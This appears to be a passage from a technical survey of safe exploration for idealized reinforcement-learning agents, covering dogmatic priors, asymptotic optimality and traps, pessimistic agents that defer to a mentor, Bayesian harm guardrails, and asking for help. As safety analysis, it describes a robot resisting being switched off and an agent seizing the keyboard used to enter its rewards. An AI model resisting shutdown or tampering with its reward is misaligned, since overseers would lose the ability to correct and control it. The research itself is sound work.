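Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The construction has four steps:

1. Take the agent's ordinary prior and treat the whole weighted mixture of worlds as a single world-model.
2. Choose any policy π that a computer can run and that does not randomize.
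3. Define a punishing world. It copies the ordinary mixture exactly for as long as the agent does what π would do. At the first action that π would not have taken, it starts paying 0, and it pays 0 for ever.
4. Mix the punishing world and the ordinary mixture in the proportion 1 to ε, where ε is a small number.

The result still gives some probability to every computable world, because the ordinary mixture is still in it.

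Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Both world-models gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number and their ratio stays at 1 to ε. The posterior probability of the punishing world is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

after every such history, however long. Now let *V* be the value of continuing with π according to the ordinary mixture. The punishing world agrees about this value, since it copies the mixture, so the agent expects *V* from π. If it departs, it gets 0 in the punishing world and at most 1 otherwise:

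$$\text{value of departing} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon$$

So whenever *V* is greater than ε, the only optimal action is the one π recommends. If ε is 0.1, the punishing world keeps a probability of about 0.91, and departing from π is worth at most about 0.09.

The agent usually keeps to π even more firmly than the bound implies, because the bound assumes that departing from π would earn a perfect reward in the ordinary worlds. With ε at 0.1, the agent divides the value of any alternative by 11. If the best alternative would ordinarily be worth 0.6, the agent values it at about 0.055 and stays with π unless it expects π to earn less than that.

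### A defect in the theory

The proof doesn't require π to be a good policy, and Leike and Hutter presented the theorem as a serious problem for AIXI. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI on one slot machine forever, or in a loop, as long as this earns some reward. In the prediction task, an agent that considers only its next reward is an exception, because punishment after that doesn't affect its choices.

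It follows that for any computable policy, some prior makes AIXI do almost exactly as well as that policy in every possible world. Rewards far in the future count for little, so ε only has to be small enough to hold the agent to the policy for a long initial stretch. If the agent has a finite lifetime, each policy is the only optimal one under some prior, and all policies are equally good under another, called the *indifference prior*. The Legg–Hutter score, a well-known measure of machine intelligence, averages an agent's reward over all computable worlds using a universal prior. The theorem undermines this measure because, with a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing gets very nearly the highest score.

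For an agent that only makes predictions, a strange prior does limited damage. With ε at 0.1, the construction reduces the weight of the ordinary worlds by a factor of 11, and a few informative observations would normally make up for this. But an agent that acts also chooses its observations. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns the true value of its own policy while following it. However, it may never learn the value of the actions it doesn't take, which is also why the "grain of truth" argument from the previous section fails here.

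Even without a dogmatic prior, the agent's beliefs about the unexplored parts of the world determine when it stops exploring. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran approximations of AIXI on a 10 × 10 grid with one hidden reward dispenser. When the prior implied exactly one dispenser, the agent found it and stopped exploring. When every square had an independent chance of containing one, the agent kept searching after finding the only dispenser and earned less reward. The grid contained nothing dangerous, so the experiment shows how the prior affects exploration but not how it affects safety.

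### Holding an agent to a trusted policy

A designer could use a dogmatic prior to keep a kitchen robot to a policy π that people already trust, such as a careful cook's routine. The robot would then make no dangerous experiments as long as it expected more than ε reward from the routine. By the first corollary, it would also do almost as well as the routine in any kitchen, even one for which its world-models were completely wrong.

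The designer can do this without a list of dangers, because the punishing world makes every departure from the policy look disastrous, including those whose dangers nobody has thought of. The sampling methods in the previous section could only oversample dangers that the description of the tasks included.

The drawback is that harmless departures from the policy also look disastrous to the agent. If the cook always walks the long way round the table, the robot will never try the short way, although trying it once would do no harm. The agent also repeats the policy's mistakes, so a dogmatic prior can only be as safe as the policy it protects. If the cook leaves a cloth too near the stove, so will the robot, even if its ordinary world-models predict a fire, unless the fire would make the routine almost worthless.

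A designer could instead simply run π, or train a network to imitate it. The dogmatic agent departs from π only when it expects very little reward from following it, so only those cases can give it an advantage over imitation. Leike and Hutter explain that the agent then "does not have much to lose". Sometimes a designer would want the agent to depart from π. For example, if π is "pull the known lever" and that lever breaks, trying another one is sensible.

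In other cases it is dangerous. Suppose the routine includes letting people switch the robot off, and a robot that is off gets no reward. When someone reaches for the switch, continuing with π is worth almost 0, while resisting may be worth up to 0.09, so the prior no longer holds the robot to π just when the people nearby most need it to. Rewarding the robot for being off would solve this problem, but the designer would have to think of every situation in which the trusted policy gets little reward.

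In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that hands control to a mentor when its prospects are poor. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large loss, −*L*, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. If *L* is 99, a 1 percent chance of getting the loss forever lowers the expected value from 1 to 0. If the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the action, so the agent doesn't improvise when it has little left to lose. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, which lets the agent learn strategies it would not have tried by itself. This design avoids two weaknesses of the dogmatic prior, but it needs a mentor who can step in.

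Another weakness is that the agent relies on a false belief. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain that the agent never corrects this belief because it never deviates from its policy. They think the problem could be worse for agents that treat their own actions as evidence about the world. Such an agent may believe that departing from its policy is itself a strong sign that it lives in a low-reward universe. They prove that such beliefs can make any deterministic policy the agent's best response.

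An accidental departure from π could remove the agent's caution all at once, though. In the punishing world, a positive reward after a departure has zero probability. If a software fault makes the robot take an action that π would not have taken, and the next reward is 0.3, the probability of the punishing world drops from 0.91 to 0. The robot is left with its ordinary prior, which may allow all the experiments that the dogmatic prior was blocking, including dangerous ones. A prior made of many punishing worlds, each punishing a different set of departures, should be more robust, because a safe departure of one kind would then be only weak evidence about the others.

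### The matching training tasks

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved the theorem again in a form that is easier to turn into a task distribution. Each possible world gets a punishing twin, which behaves exactly like it until the agent departs from π. The twins together have weight 1 − ε and the original worlds have weight ε, so departing is worth at most ε. With ε at 0.1, a designer could build the matching mix as follows:

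1. The training program draws an ordinary task, for example a kitchen.
2. With probability 0.9 it switches on a penalty for this task, without telling the agent.
3. A copy of π reads the same history as the agent and works out what it would do at each step. If the penalty is on, the first action that differs from π's sets the reward to 0 and blanks out the observations.
4. The punishment lasts until the end of the trial, and a new episode does not lift it.

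While the agent follows π, it sees the same things whether the penalty is on or off, so its evidence never changes the 0.9.

In the 20-step lever task with π as "pull the known lever", following π earns 10. Departing from π earns at most 20 in the one task in ten without a penalty, so it averages at most 2 across all tasks. Penalty tasks make up 90 percent of this mix, but any share above half would make departing the worse choice. If π's expected reward were always more than 0.9 of the highest possible reward, a 10 percent share would be enough. A better trusted policy therefore requires fewer penalty tasks, which leaves more training time for ordinary tasks.

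Training a network on such a mix would be harder than defining it. The theorem is about a policy that never randomizes. If the trusted policy does, the program can't recognise a departure by comparing single actions, and the designer would need another rule, such as punishing only actions the trusted policy would never take. An untrained network would also trigger the penalty almost immediately. With four actions, it would match π for three steps in a row about once in 64 attempts. The designer would probably have to start with a network that already imitates π, which makes the comparison with plain imitation even more important.

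Once a network has learned to follow π perfectly, it no longer visits histories in which it has departed from π, so training doesn't shape what it would do there. If it departed by accident, it could do almost anything next. The theorem describes what an ideal Bayesian agent would do with this mix of tasks, and a later section covers whether real networks would learn the same prior.

### What it takes to be optimal in every world

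The opposite approach is to make the agent explore until it acts optimally in whatever world it is in. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this goal. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its value approaches the best possible value in every world under consideration. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between the two values, averaged over time, shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

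AIXI fails to reach even the weaker standard. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over all computable worlds can reach it, because there are worlds where the agent eventually stops exploring. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". Even with an ordinary universal prior, the agent can judge that exploring further isn't worth the expected loss, so it keeps its current strategy and misses any better option that opens up later.

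Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has a prior probability of one half of always giving 0; otherwise, it gives 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent first tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the second action will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Trying it again at any later time is worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with the first action, even if the second began giving 1 at step 101.

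Other agents explore enough. Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal in this setting if it acts on each sampled world for long enough. *BayesExp* adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if it looks only a limited distance ahead. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, but Inq decides at random when to explore.

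None of these guarantees protects an agent from traps. Once the agent is in a trap, no policy can do better from there, so whatever it does counts as optimal, as Lattimore and Hutter pointed out about their own definitions. Cohen and colleagues later proved that if the true world offers no way to get almost perfect rewards for ever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or reach a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally also do itself harm.

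The first part of the proof shows that the agent has to keep trying every behaviour. Suppose it tries some behaviour only a finite number of times. Then there is another computable world that looks exactly the same up to the point where the agent stops, but where one more attempt would bring perfect rewards for ever. The agent has no evidence against this world, and to be optimal in every world it would have to succeed there too, so it can never stop trying the behaviour. For the second part, if destruction remains possible, some behaviour has at least a fixed chance of causing it each time, and the agent repeats that behaviour without end. If that chance is 1 percent, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

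This argument reverses the one about dogmatic priors. The dogmatic agent never experiments because it can't rule out a punishment without departing from π, whereas the asymptotically optimal agent can never stop experimenting because it can't rule out a reward without another attempt. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out, but an agent that has to be optimal in every computable world would have to jump.

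The theorem covers unlimited time and doesn't estimate how soon the agent comes to harm. The version for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker, because it allows opportunities for destruction to remain if they become rare enough. Still, the required exploration is extreme in practice as well as in the limit. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very probably harmful or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues write that AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior" in comparison.

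An agent needs a good prior to avoid some traps. Leike gives an example with two possible worlds and two actions. In the first world, one action leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to 0 for ever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent must choose before it has any evidence, so no method of exploration can do well in both worlds, and only a prior that favours the true one can help. This is why Ebtekar and Cohen write that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or is steered into them.

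The conflict is much milder if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike proved that in such worlds, with suitable discounting of future rewards, an asymptotically optimal agent's average loss per step shrinks to zero. Dogmatic priors also stop holding the agent to one policy if all the worlds it considers are finite and let it get from any state to any other, and if it looks further ahead over time. A temporary punishment then takes away too little reward to deter it from exploring.

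Meulemans and colleagues say that finding a safe way to explore that overcomes dogmatic beliefs is "a critical open challenge" in environments with traps. Cohen and colleagues responded by giving up on optimality in every world. Their next agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to a mentor, and they guarantee only that it will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

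## Pessimistic agents that plan for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, as Mentee does, from the same year, but also plans for the worst case among the worlds it finds plausible. Like AIXI, it is an idealized agent with no limit on its computing power. In a complicated world, designers can't list every bad outcome and program an agent to avoid them all, so Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that would avoid disasters nobody had described to it.

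### Choosing the plausible worlds

The agent starts with a prior over a list of world-models, which may be infinitely long, and updates it by Bayes' rule. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to more than β.
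3. For each policy, it works out the expected future reward in each of these models and keeps only the lowest figure, the policy's *pessimistic value*.
4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

In symbols, with *M*<sub>β</sub> for the models chosen in the second step, the agent's policy is

$$\pi_\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in M_\beta} V(\pi, \nu)$$

Values lie between 0 and 1, as in the previous section. Suppose a known lever is worth 0.5 and the agent has three models of a new lever. The new lever is worth 1 in model A (posterior probability 0.7), 0.8 in model B (probability 0.2), and 0 in model C (probability 0.1), where it is a trap.

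| β | Models in the set | Worst case for the new lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A | 1 | new lever |
| 0.85 | A, B | 0.8 | new lever |
| 0.95 | A, B, C | 0 | known lever |

A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs values the new lever at 0.86 and pulls it.

The agent is pessimistic about which world it is in, but not about chance within a world. If a lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise under every model in the set, the lever's pessimistic value is 0.5.

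### When the agent asks its mentor

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what is safe. It therefore keeps a second list of hypotheses, the *mentor-models*, each a guess at the mentor's policy. It updates them only on steps where the mentor acted.

Before each action, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities. It then calculates *X*, the value of following that mentor-model in that world. Let *Y* be the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy and *Z* a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly between 0 and 2. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if

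$$X > Y + Z$$

If *X* is 0.9 and *Y* is 0.5, this happens with probability 0.2. The probability falls to 0.05 if *X* is only 0.6, and to 0 if *X* is no higher than *Y*. The rule is based on Thompson sampling, but here a hopeful guess about the world leads the agent to ask the mentor instead of experimenting.

The agent also defers whenever *Y* is 0, which means that every policy it could follow is worthless in at least one plausible world. Cohen and Hutter call this the *zero condition*.

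### Three guarantees

All the results assume that the true world is among the world-models and the mentor's real policy is among the mentor-models. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to 0.

To see why, suppose the mentor's policy kept a fixed advantage over the agent's. The agent would keep deferring with a fixed probability, so it would see the results of the mentor's policy over longer and longer stretches. Cohen and Hutter prove that all the models in the top set eventually predict these results correctly. The pessimistic value of the mentor's policy would therefore rise to its true value, and the agent would choose that policy or a better one. Any remaining advantage would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting shrinks it toward zero.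 Once the advantage is gone, *X* rarely exceeds *Y* by much, and the agent stops asking. The proof doesn't show how long this takes.

The third guarantee concerns safety. An *event* is a set of histories that each end with an action, and it happens when the agent's actual history is one of them. For example, an event might be the robot turning on the gas in an empty kitchen. For any event below a certain level of complexity, designers can set β high enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it.

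The designers only need an upper limit on the computation it would take to detect the event, and don't have to define it. Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" in a forum post with the same title as the paper (michaelcohen, 2020). The post also explains that the theorem applies to delayed harm, because taking an action that will probably cause a disaster later is itself an event that happens as soon as the agent acts, though detecting it may take more computation.

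### Why an unprecedented event looks worthless

The proof uses a punishing world, like the construction of a dogmatic prior, but here only one event brings the punishment and the agent can depart from a policy in any other way:

1. Let μ be the true world. Let μ<sub>E</sub> be a copy of it that pays 0 for ever once the event *E* has happened.
2. The agent's list has to include μ<sub>E</sub>. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by putting every world-model on the list that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory. A program for μ<sub>E</sub> only has to run μ and check for *E* at each step, so it stays within the limits if the check is easy enough.
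3. As with the dogmatic prior, evidence can't change the ratio of the two worlds' weights until the punishment starts. Call this ratio *c*<sub>E</sub>.
4. The true world's posterior probability is unlikely to fall far, because the evidence comes from the true world. The chance that it ever drops to a tenth of its prior value is at most one in ten, and the same holds for any other fraction.
5. The models left out of the set have a total weight below 1 − β. If μ<sub>E</sub> has more weight than that, it must be in the set, and any policy whose next action causes *E* has a pessimistic value of 0.
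6. The agent then follows a policy with a positive pessimistic value. If there is none, the zero condition applies and the mentor decides.

If *w*(μ) is the prior probability of the true world, the agent avoids being the first to cause *E*, for its whole lifetime, with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

### How much pessimism the guarantee needs

Suppose *c*<sub>E</sub> and *w*(μ) are both 0.01.

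| β | Guaranteed probability of never causing *E* first |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | none |
| 0.9999 | 0 |
| 0.99999 | 0.9 |
| 0.999999 | 0.99 |

The formula guarantees nothing about an agent that considers 99 percent of its posterior, even though such an agent sounds very cautious. The agent might still avoid *E*, because the formula gives only a lower limit.

The product *c*<sub>E</sub>*w*(μ) is the prior probability of the punishing world, and it shrinks as the event gets more complicated. If each extra bit of description halves a model's prior, an event that takes 20 bits to describe has a *c*<sub>E</sub> of about one in a million. With *w*(μ) still at 0.01, a guarantee of 0.9 requires a β of about 0.999999999.

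So no single β covers every event. An agent that avoided every unprecedented event would be useless, because even pulling a lever for the 1,001st time is unprecedented. At any given β, the agent respects simple precedents but ignores sufficiently complicated ones.

The small prior of the true world is easier to deal with. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first *N* actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raises *w*(μ) to 0.9, the guarantee for a β of 0.99999 rises from 0.9 to about 0.999. Letting the mentor act first does not change *c*<sub>E</sub>, which stays the same until *E* happens.

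In one important case, michaelcohen expects a much lower β to be enough. Suppose people in an office type in the agent's rewards. In one world-model, reward depends on how satisfied these people are, and in another, it depends on which keys are pressed. Both models fit the evidence equally well as long as the typing is honest. If the second model were true, seizing the keyboard would be an excellent plan, and a Bayes-optimal agent might try it to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set values the plan no higher than its expected reward under the first model, which is presumably very low. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and don't claim to have settled the matter.

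### A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs

Suppose causing *E* is worth 1 in the ordinary worlds and 0 in a punishing one, and the best alternative is worth 0.5 in every world. If the punishing world has posterior weight *q*, a Bayes-optimal agent values *E* at 1 − *q* and avoids it only if *q* is above 0.5. The pessimistic agent avoids *E* whenever *q* is above 1 − β, which is 0.01 if β is 0.99.

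The pessimist's threshold also doesn't depend on how much reward it gives up by refusing. If the alternative were worth 0.001 instead of 0.5, the Bayes-optimal agent would accept almost any risk of punishment, while the pessimist would still refuse at a 1.1 percent risk. This protects people when the reward leaves out harms they care about, but it can be extremely wasteful.

The gap between the two agents is widest when there are many separate dangers. Suppose there are 20 events, each with its own punishing world of weight 0.02. The Bayes-optimal agent values each event at 0.98 and prefers any of them to the safe alternative. With β at 0.99, the pessimist has all 20 punishing worlds in its set and avoids every event. If the mentor causes one of the events and nothing bad follows, only that event's punishing world drops out of the set, and the pessimist stays cautious about the other 19 events.

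However, a pessimistic agent may leave a punishing world out of its set if the world's weight is below the cut-off, say 0.009. That world then has no influence on the agent's choices, no matter how terrible it is. A Bayes-optimal agent that expected to lose 99 in that world, instead of getting 0, would value the event at 0.1 and avoid it. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent, from the previous section, relies on large possible losses of this kind.

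### Putting the punishing worlds into training

A designer can include the punishing worlds among the training tasks. But ordinary meta-training produces at best the Bayes-optimal agent, which in the example avoids *E* only if those worlds have a weight above 0.5.

This is still feasible for events the designer can name. For each task, the training program could choose independently whether each event is punished, with a 0.6 probability that it is. The Bayes-optimal policy for this mix avoids each event until the agent has evidence that the event is safe, and evidence about one event doesn't affect the agent's caution about the others. However, the designer has to punish each event in 60 percent of tasks, while the pessimist would need it punished in little more than 1 percent.

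Methods that train directly for the worst case are closer to what the pessimistic agent does. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) trains a learner for the worst task in a collection instead of the average one. In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2020) alternate between learning how a task works and searching for the task in which the resulting policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Both methods pick the worst task from the whole family, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent considers only the worlds that are still plausible after what it has seen, and chooses them again at every step. The shortfall that Lin, Thomas and colleagues search for is also a form of regret, so the tasks their method finds need not be dangerous.

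Events that nobody has listed are harder to handle. The theorem covers them because, for every event below some complexity, the list of world-models contains a copy of the true world in which that event is punished. A designer could imitate this by generating events at random. For each task, the training program would draw a short random program that reads the history and answers yes or no. The first "yes" after one of the agent's own actions would set the reward to 0 for the rest of the trial. Cohen and Hutter don't propose this method, but it follows the structure of their proof.

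Such a mix would cover individual events very unevenly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies models that copy another model until some unprecedented event and then behave differently. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes Δ extra bits, the switching model has about 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original. Ten extra bits correspond to about one task in a thousand. Twenty correspond to about one in a million, so a network might never meet such a task in training.

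Each event can be rare, because the weights add up. If an unusual action would trigger any of 600 random events, each with a weight of 0.001, the total chance of punishment is 0.6, which is enough to deter even the Bayes-optimal agent. A pessimist avoids the action if the total is above 1 − β, because its set must then include at least one world that punishes the action.

The agent also needs a way to learn what is safe, or it would treat everything as dangerous. Each trial could begin with a mentor's demonstration, and the training program could discard any random event that occurs during the demonstration. The agent is supposed to learn that, in these tasks, things the mentor has done are safe and new things may not be.

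Finally, the random events have to involve things the agent will be able to observe after deployment. If no training kitchen has a gas alarm, no generated event will involve one. Collecting more tasks doesn't solve this completely, because simple new events never run out. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A network would therefore have to generalize from the new events in its training to new events of other kinds, and we can't infer from the theorem whether it will.

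### Objections and replies

No computer could run the agent as defined. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by looking ahead until discounting makes later rewards negligible. If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before and the tolerance is 0.01, the algorithm must plan 459 steps ahead. With ten possible combinations of action, observation and reward at each step, it would have to evaluate 10<sup>459</sup> histories for a single decision. Cohen and Hutter say that any progress in approximating Bayesian reasoning would help their agent too, but michaelcohen concedes that the approximations might not keep the safety guarantee.

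The proof also assumes that the true world and its punishing copy are both on the agent's list. This assumption is harmless if the list contains every computable world, but the calculation is then furthest from feasible. A shorter list is easier to handle, but it may leave out one or both.

The requirement that actual rewards never fall below some small positive number is less troubling. It ensures that the zero condition eventually stops occurring, so the agent doesn't keep deferring forever. Designers can usually meet it by adding a small amount to every reward. If they don't, only the results about performance and deferral no longer hold, and the agent is just as safe.

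The agent's safety depends on the mentor, because the theorem allows the mentor to cause *E*. Cohen and Hutter point out that their mentor has an easier job than a supervisor who watches the agent and steps in. A supervisor might not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but a mentor only has to avoid carrying one out. Once the mentor has done something, however, this guarantee no longer stops the agent from doing it, so a robot could leave a pan unattended if its mentor, a cook, had once done so and been lucky.

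In a comment summarizing the paper under the forum post, Rohin Shah doubts that the agent can be both safe and useful. If β is high enough to make people confident, the agent may defer all the time. The second guarantee rules this out in the limit for any β below 1, but that may take far longer than the agent's working life. michaelcohen agrees that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and that a safe one might never become much better than a human.

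Cohen and Hutter expect an agent that is 99 percent pessimistic to use any pattern it is more than 99 percent sure of, and they think people very often miss such patterns. This is their main reason for preferring it to an agent that simply imitates the mentor, though they have no general proof that the pessimistic agent will do better.

They do prove it for one toy example, which also shows a limit of the safety guarantee. A mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. The agent must eventually do at least this well from every step onwards, including steps where it chooses tails. If heads never outnumbered tails from such a step onwards, the discounted reward would be below 0.75, because the lower reward came first. So in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

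Suppose an observer is testing whether the choices come from a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure that the coin was biased. With the pessimistic agent, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually. Yet this event is unprecedented, so if β is high enough and the event is simple enough, the agent probably won't take the action that causes it. Both results can hold only if the mentor usually takes the last step. The agent's choices bring the observer close to 99 percent, and then an ordinary toss by the mentor brings the observer to 99.

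Cohen and Hutter are content with the agent's behavior here, because heads clearly yields more reward. But in a kitchen, the same pattern could mean that the robot piles cloths beside the stove and the mentor then lights the stove. The theorem covers this danger only if piling up the cloths is itself an event the agent avoids at its level of β.

### Approximations that run on a computer

michaelcohen suggests replacing the minimum over world-models with an adversary. It would take the agent's plan and search for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the plan look foolish. Researchers in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, have built something similar. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) learns a world-model from the data and then modifies it adversarially while the policy tries to do well in it. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement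 Learning* (2023) describes a family of such methods as a game in which one player picks the worst hypothesis from a set and the other picks a policy. Some offline methods also guarantee a policy at least as good as the one that collected the data, which is comparable to matching a mentor.

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested worst-case planning on situations the agent had never seen. They trained many neural networks to predict rewards from the same data, each with different random starting weights. The networks' predictions were similar for familiar situations but often differed for new ones, so the networks served as a rough posterior. The planning algorithm repeatedly drew *N* of these networks and improved the policy against the average of the *k* most pessimistic ones. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 20, it planned for the worst of 20 predictions.

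In the first test, the agent saw images of handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. It could also ask for help, which always gave a reward of 0.25. After training, the agent saw images of clothes or letters, for which no answer was correct. When the algorithm computed a separate policy for each image, the 1-of-20 version asked for help on 89 percent of the clothes and 68 percent of the letters. An agent that used a single network asked for help on less than 2 percent of these images. On familiar digits, the 1-of-20 version also asked for help less than 2 percent of the time, and its accuracy stayed above 96 percent.

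The results were much weaker when one policy had to cover all the new images. The 1-of-20 version then asked for help on only 29 percent of the clothes and at most 6 percent of the letters. The algorithm looked for the networks that were worst on average over the whole collection, and these might be optimistic about any particular image. This suggests that an approximation should look for the worst case separately for each situation, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does.

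The agent could also work out which action was cautious. In another version of the task, asking for help was a good choice only when a signal showed that help was available. The cautious policies asked far more often than the others when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked and picked answers with smaller penalties for being wrong. In a small driving simulation, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but on the road in the test. The less cautious agents almost always drove at full speed. The more pessimistic ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one beside it.

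The agent needed enough data to learn this caution. With noisy rewards, more pessimism led to more requests for help when the networks were trained on 10 percent of the digit images, but not when they were trained on 1 percent, because they hadn't learned that asking reliably earned a small reward. The method also requires an exact model of how actions change the situation, so it covers uncertainty about rewards but not about what will happen next. The disagreement between the networks came from their random starting weights and the order of their training data, rather than from a mix of tasks chosen by the designers, so the designers had little control over which new situations would make the agent cautious.

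*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning only to harm. The agent chooses actions in the usual way, and a separate *guardrail* blocks any action that looks too dangerous. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's estimate.

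The guardrail keeps a theory if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined posterior weight of that theory and all more probable ones. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives as its estimate. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.1, α must be below 0.01.

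Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. The agent had 1,024 possible reward rules to consider, few enough for exact Bayesian calculation. When α was close to 0, explosions were rare, but the guardrail blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked too little and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, which let the agent act, planning for the worst had no clear advantage, at least in this small problem, over a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior. The worst-case guardrail did about as well, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

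They list overcaution as the first open problem, because a simple theory that fits all the data may still treat harmless actions as harmful. To remedy this, they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

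## How often a cautious agent must ask for help

Cohen and Hutter proved that their pessimistic agent eventually stops asking its mentor for help, but they did not show how many questions it needs to ask first. An agent that asks at every step saves its mentor no work, while one that asks too rarely may cause irreversible harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when an agent can avoid both problems. Their agent is theoretical, like those in the last two sections, but it doesn't need a prior over possible worlds.

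### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each step, the agent sees a situation and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's *payoff* is the chance that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe, so even tiny risks matter if the run is long.

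Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, and requires only that the average loss per step shrink to zero. An agent could meet that standard and still wreck a thousand kitchens in a million steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require that, over a long enough run, the agent's total chance of catastrophe come as close to the mentor's as we like. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help must also shrink to zero as runs get longer. The agent can meet both requirements because it knows the length of the run in advance and sets stricter standards for a longer one.

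The agent never observes its payoffs, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns from the mentor's actions, using an assumption called *local generalization*. Under this assumption, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the payoff differs from the mentor's by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. If *L* is 0.1 and the distance is 0.05, copying adds at most 0.005 to the chance of catastrophe.

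### Why rare questions can fail

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps will, in some environments, almost certainly cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough, even with a perfectly safe mentor.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of the agent's two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. Which one is safe varies between sections without any pattern, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

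Suppose *L* is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

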